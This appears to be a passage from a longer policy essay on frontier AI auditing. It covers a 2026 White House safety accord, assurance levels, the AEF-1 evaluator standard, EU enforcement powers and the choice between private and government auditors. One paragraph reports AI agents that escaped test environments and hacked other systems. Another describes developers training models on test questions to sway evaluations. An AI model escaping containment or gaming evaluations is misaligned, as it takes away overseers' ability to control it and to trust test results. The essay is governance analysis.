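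### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. A company should have controls that monitor its models for biological, chemical and other dangers, and an internal team to check those controls. An external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

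The companies agreed on dates in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

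The board committee is the most promising part of the accord, because it takes bad news to people who don't run the product teams. But directors normally answer to shareholders, so the committee does little about harm to outsiders. The company also chooses its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The auditor checks only whether the controls work, not whether the company should release the model. All four layers look for danger, and none counts the benefits lost when a company is too cautious.

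Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley, objected in October that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had drafted the pledge and that it had no penalties or timeline. The December dates partly answer the second complaint. Khanna (2026) added, "We do not let airlines certify their own planes". But the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

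Other critics sell audits. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could assess controls it had helped to design. Desai's company provides accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but anyone can check the complaint against the two-page text. A working auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Rules that keep out careless auditors would serve both the public and established firms, but those firms would also gain from rules that kept out competent newcomers.

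### Assurance levels and the AEF-1 standard

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, goes much further than the accord. It sets out four levels of assurance so readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and a few internal documents | Already possible |
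| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, records of decisions, and staff in interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3. High | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet possible |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect deception | Not yet possible |

They recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it, which would give companies a reason not to withhold evidence.

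Their definition of frontier AI covers only general-purpose systems, so Foldwright's model would fall outside it. They acknowledge that specialised models can be dangerous and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover them.

The paper draws on AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They should also have enough technical access to assess whatever they are evaluating. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and the coin experiment suggests that the disclosure rule is not enough on its own. Compliance with that rule is also hard to verify from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation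 projects, but the contracts were secret, so it had to judge independence from outward signs.

A developer could also influence a review by training its model on the test questions, which it receives when evaluators test the model through its own service. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in August in which AVERI, the organisation where Miles Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini. The two sides used special hardware and partly redacted code to keep the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from AVERI. The method still required some trust in Google, but much less than handing over the questions would have.

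### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has powers that the accord and the auditing proposal lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. That is small compared with the harm a pandemic would do, so the power to restrict a model matters more than the fine.

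Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, its signatories must have independent evaluations, at least if they can find qualified evaluators. The code requires "appropriate" access for those evaluators, which it describes as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model, and at the highest they can examine all its workings and retrain it. A developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer the lowest. Signatories must also keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These records would let a later reviewer compare a company's forecasts with what happened.

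The law's exemption for research is in dispute. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the research exemption excludes such testing from the law. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

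An exemption for research spares scientists paperwork for experiments that never leave the laboratory. But if it covers everything before release, a company will face the least outside scrutiny while it is deciding how dangerous its model is. Publishing a model's weights would more clearly fall outside the exemption, because the company is then supplying the model to others. Foldwright might still fall outside the Commission's new powers, since a model that only designs proteins is probably not general-purpose.

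### Private or government auditors

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, whether charities or businesses, because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do the work alone. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. Governments partly agree. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to the trusted adoption of AI. The network's ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, thereby admit that government institutes need help, but they also want businesses to adopt AI and so have a reason to want reassuring evaluations.

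The main objection to private auditors is that they may approve whatever their clients want. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A bad audit can be worse than none if the company uses it as a defence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when they are appropriate.

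There may also be too few private auditors. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) argues that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI systems. If the law requires more audits than these people can do well, developers will get quick audits. A government that hired its own testers would draw on the same few hundred people, usually at lower salaries.

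Government testers are harder for a company to dismiss and may know more about attackers, but the troubles of the American testing centre show how exposed they can be to politicians. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after the Enron accounting scandal. A nonprofit body would inspect private auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, while government would approve its standards. To limit capture, several governments would appoint its board, with many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

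Such a body could improve the audits, but it would not decide which models a company may release. Choosing between private and government auditors is easier one task at a time. Private teams can measure what a model does, and government agencies are better placed to estimate who would misuse it. How much danger the public should accept is a political question, so a public authority should answer it. That authority would face the same pressure from industry and the same fear of blame as any other reviewer, and its decisions would bind everyone, so it needs appeals in both directions even more than a private auditor does.
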